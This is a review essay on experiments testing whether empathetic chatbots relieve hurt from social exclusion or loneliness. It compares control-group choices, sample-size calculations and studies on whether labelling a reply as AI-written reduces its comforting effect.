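People often feel better after telling someone about a bad experience, whoever is listening, and this alone might explain why Rose's users felt better. The questionnaire addresses this possibility because it asked the same eight questions, giving both groups the same chance to report what had happened. This is a useful control, but choosing "excluded" from a menu is a very limited way to confide, and people may find it easier to confide in something with a face.

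Rose also did more than sympathise. Rose told people, "I'm sure the other participants were distracted during the task", which gave them a reason for the lack of likes that had nothing to do with their introductions. This was untrue, since there were no other participants, but people who believed it had less to be upset about. A questionnaire could give the same explanation without expressing any feeling. Rose also made jokes and assured people that they had surely chosen a unique avatar. A test of empathy would have to remove the excuses, jokes and praise, or give them to both groups.

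Every participant in the experiment was excluded, which limits the second result as well as the first. Rose might repair the damage from exclusion, or it might cheer up anyone who has just finished a dull task. Telling these apart requires four groups, with included and excluded people each assigned to either Rose or the questionnaire. If Rose repairs the damage, it should help excluded people more than included people. De Gennaro and colleagues say they had too few participants for four groups and recommend this design for later work.

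The final mood measure also used a different scale. Before and after the exclusion, participants rated ten items from 1 to 5, but after step 4 they answered a single question from 1 to 7. A score of 3.77 on that question cannot be compared with a total of 13.97 on the earlier items, so the experiment did not measure recovery. Rose may have lifted people's mood while the questionnaire left it unchanged. The data fit equally well with Rose having no effect and the questionnaire lowering mood, since "Thank you for letting us know" is a cold reply to someone who has just admitted that nobody liked their introduction.

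De Gennaro and colleagues changed the scale on purpose. They worried that people who saw the same items a third time would guess the aim of the study and answer to suit it, or just repeat their earlier answers. The worry is reasonable, but one of Rose's lines, apparently for people who said they had felt bad about themselves, was "I hope this conversation lifts your spirits." That line would have revealed the purpose of the next question, though few people can have received it, since only 17 of the 128 participants gave such an answer.

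Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups valid, because their moods were alike on average before step 4. Repeating the earlier scale after the conversation would have shown any recovery and made the comparison more precise. If scores before and after the conversation correlated at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score would remove about a fifth of the standard deviation, making the same 0.3-point gap easier to detect. De Gennaro and colleagues suggest that later studies use scales similar enough to compare but different enough to disguise the repetition, or measures of mood that don't rely on people's own reports.

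Finally, the experiment did not measure belonging, self-esteem, control or meaningful existence after the conversation. Gross found that contact with a stranger restored young adults' self-esteem and their sense of being valued but not their mood, so comfort might have had more effect on these outcomes than on mood.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment with Rose, though several later studies resemble it in some ways. Even if the true effect is 0.37, a repeat with another 128 people would have only about a 55% chance of reaching significance, so a single failed replication would be weak evidence against the effect.

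Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, fixed two of the problems with the Rose experiment by running both chatbots on GPT-3.5 and measuring mood with the same 20 items before and after the conversation. One chatbot used software to detect the emotion in each message and had instructions for responding to it. The other had instructions to stay stoic and stick to the problem. The 30 participants, mostly friends and relatives of the researchers, imagined an IT problem, such as Word crashing whenever they opened it, and an emotional state to go with it, such as how they would feel at the end of a rough day at work.

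Negative feelings fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the two chatbots. People trusted the emotion-sensitive chatbot more (4.14 against 3.13 out of 5) and thought it more capable. They also tended to find it more supportive and understanding (4.21 against 3.31). This difference just missed significance (p = 0.053), though Brun and colleagues list it as significant.

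This study, which began as a class project, is weak evidence against a benefit for mood. With groups of 14 and 16 people, a simple comparison would detect an effect as large as Rose's only about one time in six. Someone pretending to be upset about Word may also have little real distress for the chatbot to relieve.

Despite its title, the preprint *Emotional expression of AI can reduce effect of social exclusion* measured how human an AI seemed, not people's mood or recovery from exclusion. It used a fictitious conversation with the AI, which contained emotional words for 53 people and none for the other 67. A questionnaire measured how socially excluded people already were, and the experiment itself did not exclude anybody. People who were more excluded saw the AI as more human, but only when it used no emotional words.

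The preprint tentatively suggests that an emotional AI works as a "social snack", a small substitute for company like rereading a message from a loved one, so people who have talked to it feel less need to imagine a person behind the program. Another possible explanation is that an AI that expresses emotions already seems about as human as it can to everybody, which would leave no room for lonely people to see it as more human. Asking about mood before and after the conversation would have tested the social snack idea more directly.

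Shaphali Gupta and two colleagues asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and needing a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot with deep empathy and emotive language, and half about one with more generic replies. Petrova (2026) reports in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* that students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better psychologically but less connected to other people. Expected closeness to the chatbot seemed to explain both effects. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot beside them in their room through augmented reality.

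The headline goes much further than the experiments, which didn't change anyone's mental health or social ties. Students only predicted how they would feel after a hypothetical conversation. Their predictions can show what people believe about chatbots, including the common worry that comfort from a machine replaces human contact, but students who have never been comforted by a chatbot may predict badly.

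In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) studied hostile comments, which are harsher than exclusion. They asked 431 people to imagine receiving a comment from a stranger on social media. The comments ranged from "Get lost" to "You deserve to die". Each person then read three replies to a request for support, one by GPT-4o, one by a member of the public and one by a mental health professional, and rated them from 1 to 7.

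| Rating | GPT-4o | Members of the public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.39 | 4.15 |
| Able to cope | 5.45 | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Wellbeing | 5.43 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Reply encourages action | 5.22 | 3.67 | 3.61 |

The differences are large (d between about 0.7 and 1.2), and they were similar among the 239 people who had experienced online harassment. But every comparison is between an AI and humans, with no neutral AI. GPT-4o also gave much more advice. In a companion study, replies from four language models contained 5.6 coping strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in human replies. The last row of the table shows the same contrast, so people may have felt better able to cope because GPT-4o told them what to do. Bergner and colleagues found that adjusting for reply length changed nothing, so length doesn't explain the differences, but the content of the advice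 still might. The wellbeing questions were about the reply (for instance, whether it made the reader more relaxed), so answering them was closer to reviewing a message than to reporting a mood.

The table compares these studies with the experiment they might have replicated.

| Study | Bad experience | Contact with the AI | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gennaro and colleagues | Staged exclusion | Conversation, mostly by menu | Questionnaire | Mood afterwards |
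| Brun and colleagues | Imagined IT problem | Conversation | Neutral chatbot | Mood before and after |
| *Emotional expression of AI can reduce effect of social exclusion* | None staged | Fictitious conversation | AI without emotional words | How human the AI seemed |
| Gupta's first experiment, in Petrova | Imagined loneliness | Written scenario | Less empathetic chatbot | Expected wellbeing |
| Bergner and colleagues | Imagined harassment | One written reply | Human replies | Feeling heard, coping, wellbeing |

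Only de Gennaro and colleagues excluded their participants before the chat. Telari and colleagues found that their warm chatbot raised people's sense of belonging and meaningful existence, but their participants had not been excluded first. Testing Telari and colleagues' two chatbots after Ostracism Online, with an included group and the same mood scale throughout, would answer most of the questions left open by the Rose experiment.

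The best support for the idea that empathy itself improves mood comes from an experiment that was not about exclusion. UCLA Anderson Review describes this experiment, in which people who talked to an empathetic chatbot reported less anger than people whose chatbot did not acknowledge their emotions. It had more than 1,200 participants, about nine times as many as the experiment with Rose. But anger is different from the hurt of being ignored, so a reply that reduces anger may not console someone who is lonely.

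## Choosing what the empathetic chatbot is compared with

How much a chatbot seems to help depends heavily on what the comparison group does. Two of the five studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues, tested a friendly companion chatbot called Jessie against five alternatives. Participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after 15 minutes of their assigned activity.

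| What the other group did | Change in their loneliness | Change with the companion | Companion's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, alone with their thoughts | +4.9 | −6.8 | 11.7 |
| Talked to a chatbot that only did sums, units and grammar | +0.5 | −8.7 | 9.2 |
| Talked to a capable assistant without emotional replies | −2.1 | −8.7 | 6.6 |
| Watched YouTube | −3.1 | −6.8 | 3.7 |
| Chatted online with another participant | −7.1 | −6.8 | −0.3 |

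The companion looks very effective if you read only the first row, but the choice of partner seems to make no difference if you read only the last. The rows are not equally reliable. The groups that did nothing, watched YouTube or talked to a human had 37 to 58 people each, after the researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for getting a question about the survey wrong. The groups that talked to the two other chatbots had more than 440 people each and were compared with a newer version of Jessie.

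### What each comparison rules out

If the person whose introduction got almost no likes feels better after ten minutes with an empathetic chatbot, many things besides empathy could explain it. Each type of control group rules out some of these explanations.

| Control group | Explanation it rules out | What could still explain a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | The hurt faded by itself | Having something to do |
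| A game or videos | Distraction | Being asked what happened |
| A form | Being asked what happened | Saying it in one's own words |
| A chance to vent | Getting it off one's chest | Getting any relevant reply |
| A very limited chatbot | The novelty of typing to a chatbot | Talking to something competent |
| A competent neutral assistant | Talking to something competent | Differences in style other than empathy |
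| A current general-purpose chatbot | Whatever ordinary chatbots already provide | Special features of the new chatbot |

The further down the table a comparison is, the harder it is to explain a benefit without empathy. The last row is an exception because an ordinary chatbot may also be kind. Comparing a specially built chatbot with an ordinary one tests whether it adds anything to what people already have on their phones.

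For the comparison in the first row, De Freitas and colleagues told the "nothing" group to spend 15 minutes without any device, person or pet. That group's loneliness rose, so part of the 11.7-point advantage is probably due to the control condition making people lonelier.

A no-conversation group can still be useful. In a week-long study, De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to Jessie every day while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions, which took about a minute and a half. Loneliness fell in the second group too, by about 1.4 points a day. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions as a caring check-in. Without that group, they might have credited Jessie with the whole decline among the people who talked to it.

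Games and videos fill the time without any conversation. The control group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, played online word games. A form, as in the experiment with Rose, adds questions about the bad experience, but choosing from a menu gives people little chance to explain themselves. A journal gives them more. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a Thai business school's account of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that the companion reduced loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did. So neither confiding nor distraction seems enough to explain the benefit. But because a journal doesn't reply, this comparison can't show whether a competent neutral chatbot would help as much.

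### Ignoring people, letting them vent or supporting them

One of the earliest experiments of this kind had better controls than most later ones. Klein, Moon and Picard reported it in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999) and at greater length in 2002. They invited 70 people to test a new web game, with a chance of winning $100. For half of the players, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. The researchers had built in these delays, but the players thought the web was slow.

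After five minutes, the computer asked each player to evaluate the game, using one of three questionnaires:

- Ignore: multiple-choice questions about the game, with no chance to report the delays or any feelings.
- Vent: questions about what had gone wrong and how the player felt, with space to write freely. The computer only thanked them.
- Support: almost the same questions as the vent version, but the computer responded when the player rated their frustration.

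Klein's master's thesis, *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1998), gives the script for the supportive version. If a player rated their frustration at 8 out of 10, the computer wrote that it sounded as if they had felt "terribly frustrated" and asked, "Is that about right?" Players who said no could correct it. The computer then said "That must feel lousy" and apologised for its part in the "crummy experience". If a player gave a 2, it said it was good to hear that the game had not been too bad.

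All three questionnaires used friendly language and took about the same time. The researchers dropped two filler questions from the supportive version to make room for the replies. This is a stricter test than comparing Rose with a form, because the vent group could say everything that the supported group could.

Players then tried the game again without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to 20, but the game was dull and there was no longer a prize. Klein and colleagues measured how long they kept playing, expecting frustrated people to quit sooner. The thesis explains that people often misjudge their own feelings or hide them to avoid looking weak.

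Supported players continued for significantly longer than both the ignored players (d ≈ 0.8) and those who could vent (d ≈ 1.2), with effect sizes calculated from the t statistics. The ignored and venting players did not differ significantly. So in this experiment, complaining without getting a reply did not help, which is evidence against the idea that people feel better just from telling someone.

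The comparison with venting has a flaw, though, because assignment to the questionnaires was not fully random. According to the thesis, Klein ran the two vent groups first to check that the delays were raising frustration, and these early volunteers may have differed from later ones.

There is also some doubt about whether the computer relieved frustration at all. If it did, its support should have made the most difference to players whose game kept freezing. But support also led people to play longer when the first game had run smoothly, and the benefit did not differ significantly between the two cases. People may simply have been nicer to a computer that had been nice to them, as in the politeness experiments of Reeves and Nass. Or the smooth game may have been frustrating too. Its slow graphics annoyed people in early tests even without delays, and in the experiment the delays raised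 frustration by only about half a standard deviation.

The experiment was too small to distinguish between these interpretations. With 11 or 12 players in each of its six groups, the benefit of support would have had to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations between frozen and smooth games to be statistically significant.

Another complication is that the apology came from the machine that had seemingly caused the problem. It may work differently from a bystander's sympathy, which is what a chatbot gives when it consoles someone about a group's lack of interest.

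### One model as companion, assistant and calculator

The fourth study by De Freitas and colleagues is the largest of these experiments that gave every group a chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first, Jessie, was instructed to be caring and friendly. The second was an assistant that could help with any topic but gave no emotional responses. The third could help only with grammar, unit conversion and basic arithmetic, and declined all other requests.

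Afterwards, people rated how much they felt heard, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". They also rated the chatbot's performance, such as whether it could keep track of the context. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Average score | Companion | Capable assistant | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness before | 36.3 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Loneliness after | 27.5 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
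| Feeling heard | 70.6 | 24.9 | 11.5 |
| Performance | 82.3 | 68.9 | 51.2 |

Using all three chatbots lets us split the companion's advantage into parts. The companion, Jessie, reduced loneliness by 9.2 points more than the limited chatbot did. The capable assistant reduced it by 2.6 points more than the limited chatbot, which is roughly the benefit of having a competent partner. The other 6.6 points came from whatever made Jessie different from the assistant. If the limited chatbot had been the only control, we would have credited all 9.2 points to Jessie's manner.

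The published effect size for companion against assistant is d = 0.38 (t = 5.79), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.51. This is much more precise than the 0.02 to 0.72 for Rose. But the two values of d are not directly comparable. De Freitas and colleagues divided by the spread of people's changes in loneliness, about 17 points, while de Gennaro and colleagues divided by the spread of people's final scores. The final loneliness scores differed by 6.2 points, and the spread of the scores themselves was about 29, so the equivalent of Rose's 0.37 is

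d = 6.2 / 29 ≈ 0.21

The companion therefore did better than a competent, unemotional chatbot, but the effect was small by conventional standards. It was also brief. The researchers describe a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness", as quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

De Freitas and colleagues estimated that the difference in feeling heard accounted for 6.1 points of the gap between companion and assistant, and the difference in performance for 2.7. These add up to more than the 6.6-point gap because the analysis also estimated that other influences narrowed it by about two points. They conclude that feeling heard mattered more than performance. But they did not randomize either one, so, as in the analysis by Telari and colleagues, a general liking for the chatbot, rather than empathy, could explain the result.

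The performance scores support that worry. The companion and the assistant ran on the same model, yet people rated the companion 13 points higher for performance. Either liking Jessie made people rate it more generously, or the instructions made the assistant worse at conversation. Several other differences between the two chatbots also remained.

| | Companion | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Jessie | AI assistant |
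| Notice while composing | "Jessie is writing" | "Processing your request, please wait" |
| Label on every message | None | "Message generated by AI system" |
| Instructed style | Caring and friendly | Formal, concise and task-focused, without personal interaction |

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend* is based on an interview with Stefano Puntoni, one of the four researchers. It describes the best-performing chatbot as "helpful, empathetic, friendly, and upbeat". An upbeat chatbot might lift someone's spirits even without empathy.

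The assistant was also an odd companion for 15 minutes, because people had no task for it and it was instructed to avoid being personal. In the smaller study, people who watched YouTube reported a slightly larger drop in loneliness than the assistant's users did here. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore reflect how dull the assistant was. A better control would have the same name and typing notice as the empathetic chatbot, chat about the user's day, ask follow-up questions and remember the answers, and leave out only the expressions of understanding and concern.

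### When the comparison chatbot is already kind

A control can also be too similar to the empathetic chatbot. In *Moodie*, Tsai, Cherng and Liao (2026) tested a chatbot for fear of missing out, the worry that other people are having good experiences without you. Its coping advice covers feeling excluded and getting fewer responses than expected, so it would suit the person whose introduction got so few likes.

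The chatbot Moodie ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to act as a warm counsellor, keep replies to about 150 words and suggest coping strategies. Users could switch between emotional support and practical suggestions. Ten people used Moodie for at least 15 minutes a day for a week, and 11 used GPT-4o without special instructions. All 21 had scored above 3 out of 5 on a questionnaire about fear of missing out.

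Fear of missing out, self-blame and brooding all fell significantly over the week, but Moodie's users did not improve more than GPT-4o's. In interviews, however, the two groups described their chatbots very differently. One of Moodie's users said it "could become a kind of friend". All of GPT-4o's users said its replies lacked emotional depth and were too formal. One complained that its replies offered some support at the beginning and end, with a list in between.

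Tsai and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots reduced fear of missing out to a similar extent, but their groups of 10 and 11 were too small to show that. With groups this size, a simple comparison needs a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance, so Moodie could have been a good deal better or worse than the other chatbot without the researchers detecting it.

The study by Tsai and colleagues also doesn't show that either chatbot helped, because it had no group that only answered questions. The researchers recruited people for their high scores, and people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). In the week-long study with Jessie, loneliness also fell in the group that only answered questions.

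Even in a much larger study, this baseline would have made a difference hard to find. GPT-4o comforts people without being told to, and Tsai and colleagues describe its replies as longer and more general but still comforting. Both groups therefore got some sympathy, so the experiment could only test the effect of more sympathy or a better kind. Extra sympathy may add little, since nearly all the gain in ratings in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues came from going from minimal to medium empathy.

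A rough calculation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In the De Freitas study, people rated the unemotional assistant 25 for feeling heard and the companion 71. Suppose an ordinary chatbot would score 48, halfway between them, and that loneliness falls in proportion to how heard people feel. Comparing the same companion with the ordinary chatbot would then halve its advantage in reducing loneliness, from d ≈ 0.2 to d ≈ 0.1.

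An ordinary chatbot isn't always this warm. In the first experiment by Telari and colleagues, the default version scored about the same as the one that kept to facts, so researchers who use a general-purpose chatbot as the control have to check how empathetic people find it.

### How many people each comparison needs

The closer the control is to the empathetic chatbot, the smaller the difference, and the more people an experiment needs to detect it. If there are n people in each group, the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, has a standard error of about √(2/n). An estimate is significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to get past that point, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So

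d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and rearranging gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For a medium effect (d = 0.5), this gives 63 people per group, almost the same as Heyselaar's 64. Here are the results for the comparisons in this section.

| Control group | Assumed d | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A form, as with Rose | 0.37 | 115 | 230 |
| A competent, unemotional chatbot | 0.2 | about 390 | about 780 |
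| A chatbot that is already fairly kind | 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 3,140 |

De Gennaro and colleagues had 64 people per group, a little over half the number needed to detect a true effect of 0.37. A study comparing an empathetic chatbot with an unemotional one could reasonably plan for an effect of 0.2, based on the 0.21 in the De Freitas study, although that study measured loneliness rather than mood.

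Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by also measuring mood before the chat and adjusting for it. If the two measurements correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.6, that is 0.64, so 390 people per group becomes about 250.

### Crossing exclusion with empathy

To isolate the effect of empathy on people who have been left out, researchers could run the four-group experiment that de Gennaro and colleagues recommended, but replace the questionnaire with a neutral chatbot. They would randomly assign each person to get few likes or an average number, and then to talk to the empathetic chatbot or the neutral one, which makes four groups, or cells.

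| | Neutral chatbot | Empathetic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Few likes** | Cell A | Cell B |
| **Average number of likes** | Cell C | Cell D |

The two chatbots would use the same model, name and typing notice, ask the same questions, remember the same details and write replies of similar length. Neither would make excuses for the other members or praise the user's introduction, both of which Rose did. Only the expressions of understanding and concern would differ. People would rate their mood on the same scale before the exclusion, after it and after the chat, and then rate how empathetic and how competent they found the chatbot.

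If empathy repairs the harm done by exclusion, B should beat A by more than D beats C. Statisticians call the gap between these two differences an interaction:

interaction = (B − A) − (D − C)

This is the test that came out non-significant for Klein and colleagues, and it takes many more people than a comparison of two groups. The interaction combines four averages, each with its own random error, so its standard error is √(4/n), where n is now the number of people in each cell. The same reasoning as before gives

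n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

where d is now the size of the interaction. If empathy improves excluded people's mood by 0.37 standard deviations and does nothing for the others, the interaction is also 0.37, and the experiment needs about 230 people per cell, or 920 in total. If the benefit to excluded people is 0.2, it needs about 785 per cell, or 3,140 in total.

These are the favourable cases, because a kind chatbot would probably please included people a little too, which would raise D and shrink the interaction. If empathy helps included people half as much as excluded people, an effect of 0.37 among the excluded leaves an interaction of only 0.185, and the experiment needs about 920 people in every cell.

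The mood scale could also produce an interaction even if empathy would have pleased everyone equally, because people who got plenty of likes may already be near the top, with little room to score higher. Researchers can check whether many people in cells C and D chose the highest score, and a scale with more steps at the top would reduce the problem.

The empathetic chatbot also needs suitable replies for cell D, where participants have just had a pleasant time and condolences would sound absurd. Klein's script already had them, because its replies depended on how bad the player said they felt.

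An experiment of this size is clearly feasible online, where De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,479 people for a single study. If mood is also measured before the chat and correlates at 0.6 with mood afterwards, the number needed falls from 230 people per cell to about 150, or 600 in total, which is less than half of what that study recruited.

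## Allowing for what users know about the speaker

Everyone in that four-group experiment would know that a machine was answering them, and knowing this could change how a kind sentence affects them. A friend who writes "I'm sorry your introduction got so little attention" has taken the trouble to write, probably knows how it feels to be ignored, and might click "like", none of which is true of a program. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that the abilities to feel, care and be invested in a relationship make social support effective, and that people see AI as lacking them.

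People may still enjoy the kindness while knowing all this. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness" in which users know that a chatbot can't care about them but feel connected to it anyway. One user of Replika, a companion app, knew that the chatbot was an AI but wrote that "she does genuinely make me happy".

### Separating the words from the label

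To test how much it matters whether users think a reply came from a person or an AI, researchers give everyone the same kind of reply, but deceptively tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. They attribute any difference between the two groups to the label. Comparing a chatbot's reply with a person's wouldn't isolate this effect, because the words would differ too.

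Telling users that a chatbot is a machine can lower their ratings without affecting the comparison between an empathetic chatbot and a neutral one. Here are invented mood scores for people whose introductions got few likes.

| What the reader believes | Neutral reply | Sympathetic reply | What sympathy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| A machine wrote it, and the label lowers both scores | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
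| A machine wrote it, and the label lowers only the sympathetic score | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, sympathy helps as much from a machine as from a person, even though the machine is worse company. In the third row, sympathy from a machine has less than half the benefit it has from a person. Only an experiment that varies both the reply and the label can tell these cases apart, and most experiments on labels used kind replies in every condition.

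### The same replies under two labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply from a human or an AI, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, more understood and more connected to the responder than the human replies did. Replies labelled as AI were rated worse than those labelled as human. When the labels were true, the two effects cancelled, and people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI, according to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

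Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine experiments with 6,282 people to study how people respond to a reply when they think a human or an AI wrote it. An AI wrote every reply. In the first experiment, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for an answer they thought either an AI or another participant was writing. The researchers had instructed the model to show understanding, share the feeling and express care. People found the reply more empathic if they thought a person had written it (d = 0.34).

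Across the nine experiments, people also felt more supported, with more positive emotions and fewer negative ones, when a reply was labelled as human. This held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This points towards the third row of the table above, in which the AI label hurts the warmest replies most.

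People also found a reply less empathic and supportive the more they thought an AI had helped the supposed human. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read medical advice and likewise rated it less empathic when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human" (d = 0.27). The label "human + AI" lowered ratings almost as much (d = 0.26).

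Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first experiment with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 348 recruits, 272 remained after exclusions, mostly for failing an attention check. The gap was at least as large as before (d = 0.47). It was again larger for shared feeling and care than for understanding, where it was not significant. Still, people rated the reply highly either way, giving it 9.2 out of 10 when they thought a person had written it and 8.5 when they thought an AI had.

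### Closeness to students who did not exist

Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness instead of empathy. Their 492 participants, students aged 18 to 35, answered eight questions in what looked like a live chat, and after each one they read their partner's answer to the same question. The questions were either small talk or personal, such as what they valued most in a friendship. Six real students had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the rest after being told to invent six students. Random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds made it seem that someone was typing.

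The partner's answers therefore did not depend on anything the participant wrote. Any closeness came from what the partner revealed, so the experiment provides little evidence about empathy, but it is a clean test of the label's effect.

The first of the two studies told everyone that their partner was human. After personal questions, people felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale of overlapping circles, p = 0.028, d ≈ 0.36). After small talk, they felt closer to the real students, but the difference was not significant. The invented students used more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, which fits the idea that the AI's self-disclosure created the closeness, but the word counts cover only six sets of answers from each source.

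The second study used only personal questions and told some people that their partner was an AI. Closeness averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label (p = 0.028, d ≈ 0.25). The results for all four groups can be roughly reconstructed from the published averages.

| Who wrote the answers | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

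The AI's advantage was 0.63 points with the human label and close to zero with the AI label. The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which fits these numbers but is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage gave p = 0.155, so the smaller advantage under the AI label could easily be due to chance.

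The label also had much of its effect before the eight questions began. Between the warm-up questions and the end, closeness rose by 1.21 points among people who expected a human and by 1.03 among people who expected an AI. That difference accounts for only 0.18 of the final 0.45-point gap, so about 0.27 was already there. People also wrote less when they thought they were talking to an AI (182 words on average, against 198), and those who wrote less felt less close. Part of the gap may come from people putting in less effort, and a chatbot could perhaps regain that effort over time.

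### Experiments in which the label made no difference

Folk, Yu and Dunn (2024), in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, come closest to the design this question needs, because they varied both how the partner replied and whether people believed the partner was a chatbot or a human. Across Studies 1a and 1b, 801 people shared good news with a partner who responded either supportively or less supportively. How they felt afterwards depended on the partner's style of response, not on whether they thought the partner was human.

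If this is right, the second row of the invented table was too pessimistic, and supportive words do as much good from a machine as from a person. *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?* (Folk, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes what people felt in more detail. People who thought they had talked to a highly responsive chatbot reported more rapport, more social connection and a better mood than people who thought they had talked to a less responsive human.

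Study 2 made this comparison in real conversations. Its 201 participants felt more socially connected in a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than in one with a less supportive human. Both the partner and the amount of support differed, so the result shows only that support can outweigh the disadvantage of being a machine. Most people seeking comfort would not choose an unsupportive human as the alternative.

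Earlier work on distress had similar results to Studies 1a and 1b. Ho (2018), in *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, varied whether replies were validating or invalidating and whether they were labelled as coming from a chatbot or a human. People's immediate reactions depended on the reply, not the label, but the label did affect what they disclosed and their later wellbeing. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes another experiment, in which a hidden human wrote all the messages. People felt better and more understood after talking about their feelings than after talking about facts, and it made no difference whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

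### Why the results conflict

| Study | What people talked about | Format | Effect of the machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and colleagues, 1a and 1b | Good news | Exchange with a partner | None found on feelings |
| Ho | Distress | Supportive conversation | None found on immediate reactions |
| Public Health Post | Feelings or facts | Live chat | None found on benefits |
| Yin and colleagues | A complex situation | Written reply | Felt less heard |
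| Rubin and colleagues, first study | An emotional experience | One reply | Less empathic, d = 0.34 |
| Zhao | An emotional experience | One reply | Less empathic, d = 0.47 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Personal questions | Eight prewritten answers | Less close, d ≈ 0.25 |

Ho's participants talked about their struggles, and the label made no difference to their immediate reactions. This counts against the explanation that good news needs only enthusiasm, while distress calls for someone who knows what it is like.

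The label still matters in a live conversation, where people have more to go on than in a single message. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, people had two short live chats, both with chatbots, but believed that one was with a human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that they disclosed more to the supposed human and found it more supportive. Each person experienced both labels, which invites comparison and may exaggerate the effect.

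The studies conflict partly because they use different measures. People think about who wrote a reply when asked how empathic it was, but not when asked about their own mood. Rubin and colleagues found effects on emotions too, however, so the difference in measures can't fully explain the conflict.

The design used by Folk and colleagues may explain more. Their label effect is an average over supportive and less supportive replies. If the machine label lowers the score of a warm reply by 0.34 standard deviations but doesn't affect a cool one, which has no warmth to discount, the average effect would be 0.17. If Studies 1a and 1b had about 400 people each, half under each label, each would detect an effect of 0.17 only about 40% of the time, and both would miss it more than a third of the time. Their null result is therefore compatible with a penalty on warm replies alone, but not with a penalty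 of 0.34 on every reply, which each study would have had more than a 90% chance of detecting.

When the experiments were run may also matter. Ho's experiment and the earlier version of Folk's came before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had strong opinions about machines that console them. Kleinert and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and they warn that attitudes to AI can change a good deal over time. The role of timing is a guess, and repeating the good-news experiment now would test it.

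Labeling a warm reply as AI-written probably makes it somewhat less effective, by roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation, though a large difference in the quality of the replies matters more. Experiments that tell all participants they are talking to an AI already include this reduction in their results, but they still have to give both groups the same reminders. In the large experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, only the unemotional assistant's messages carried an AI label, which may account for some of the companion's advantage.

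### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

Labels also affect whom people turn to. Rubin and colleagues found that people consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. Anat Perry, who led the research, told Nautilus that people in one experiment could get an immediate reply from a chatbot or wait for one from a human. Forty per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human. They said they wanted someone who could truly understand them, share their emotions and care.

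The other 60% took the chatbot, so the result shows a strong preference among a minority. A reply that arrives in two years can't comfort someone about a snub today. People who would wait for it must therefore value a human response for some reason other than quick relief, and a mood question asked ten minutes after a chat can't measure that.

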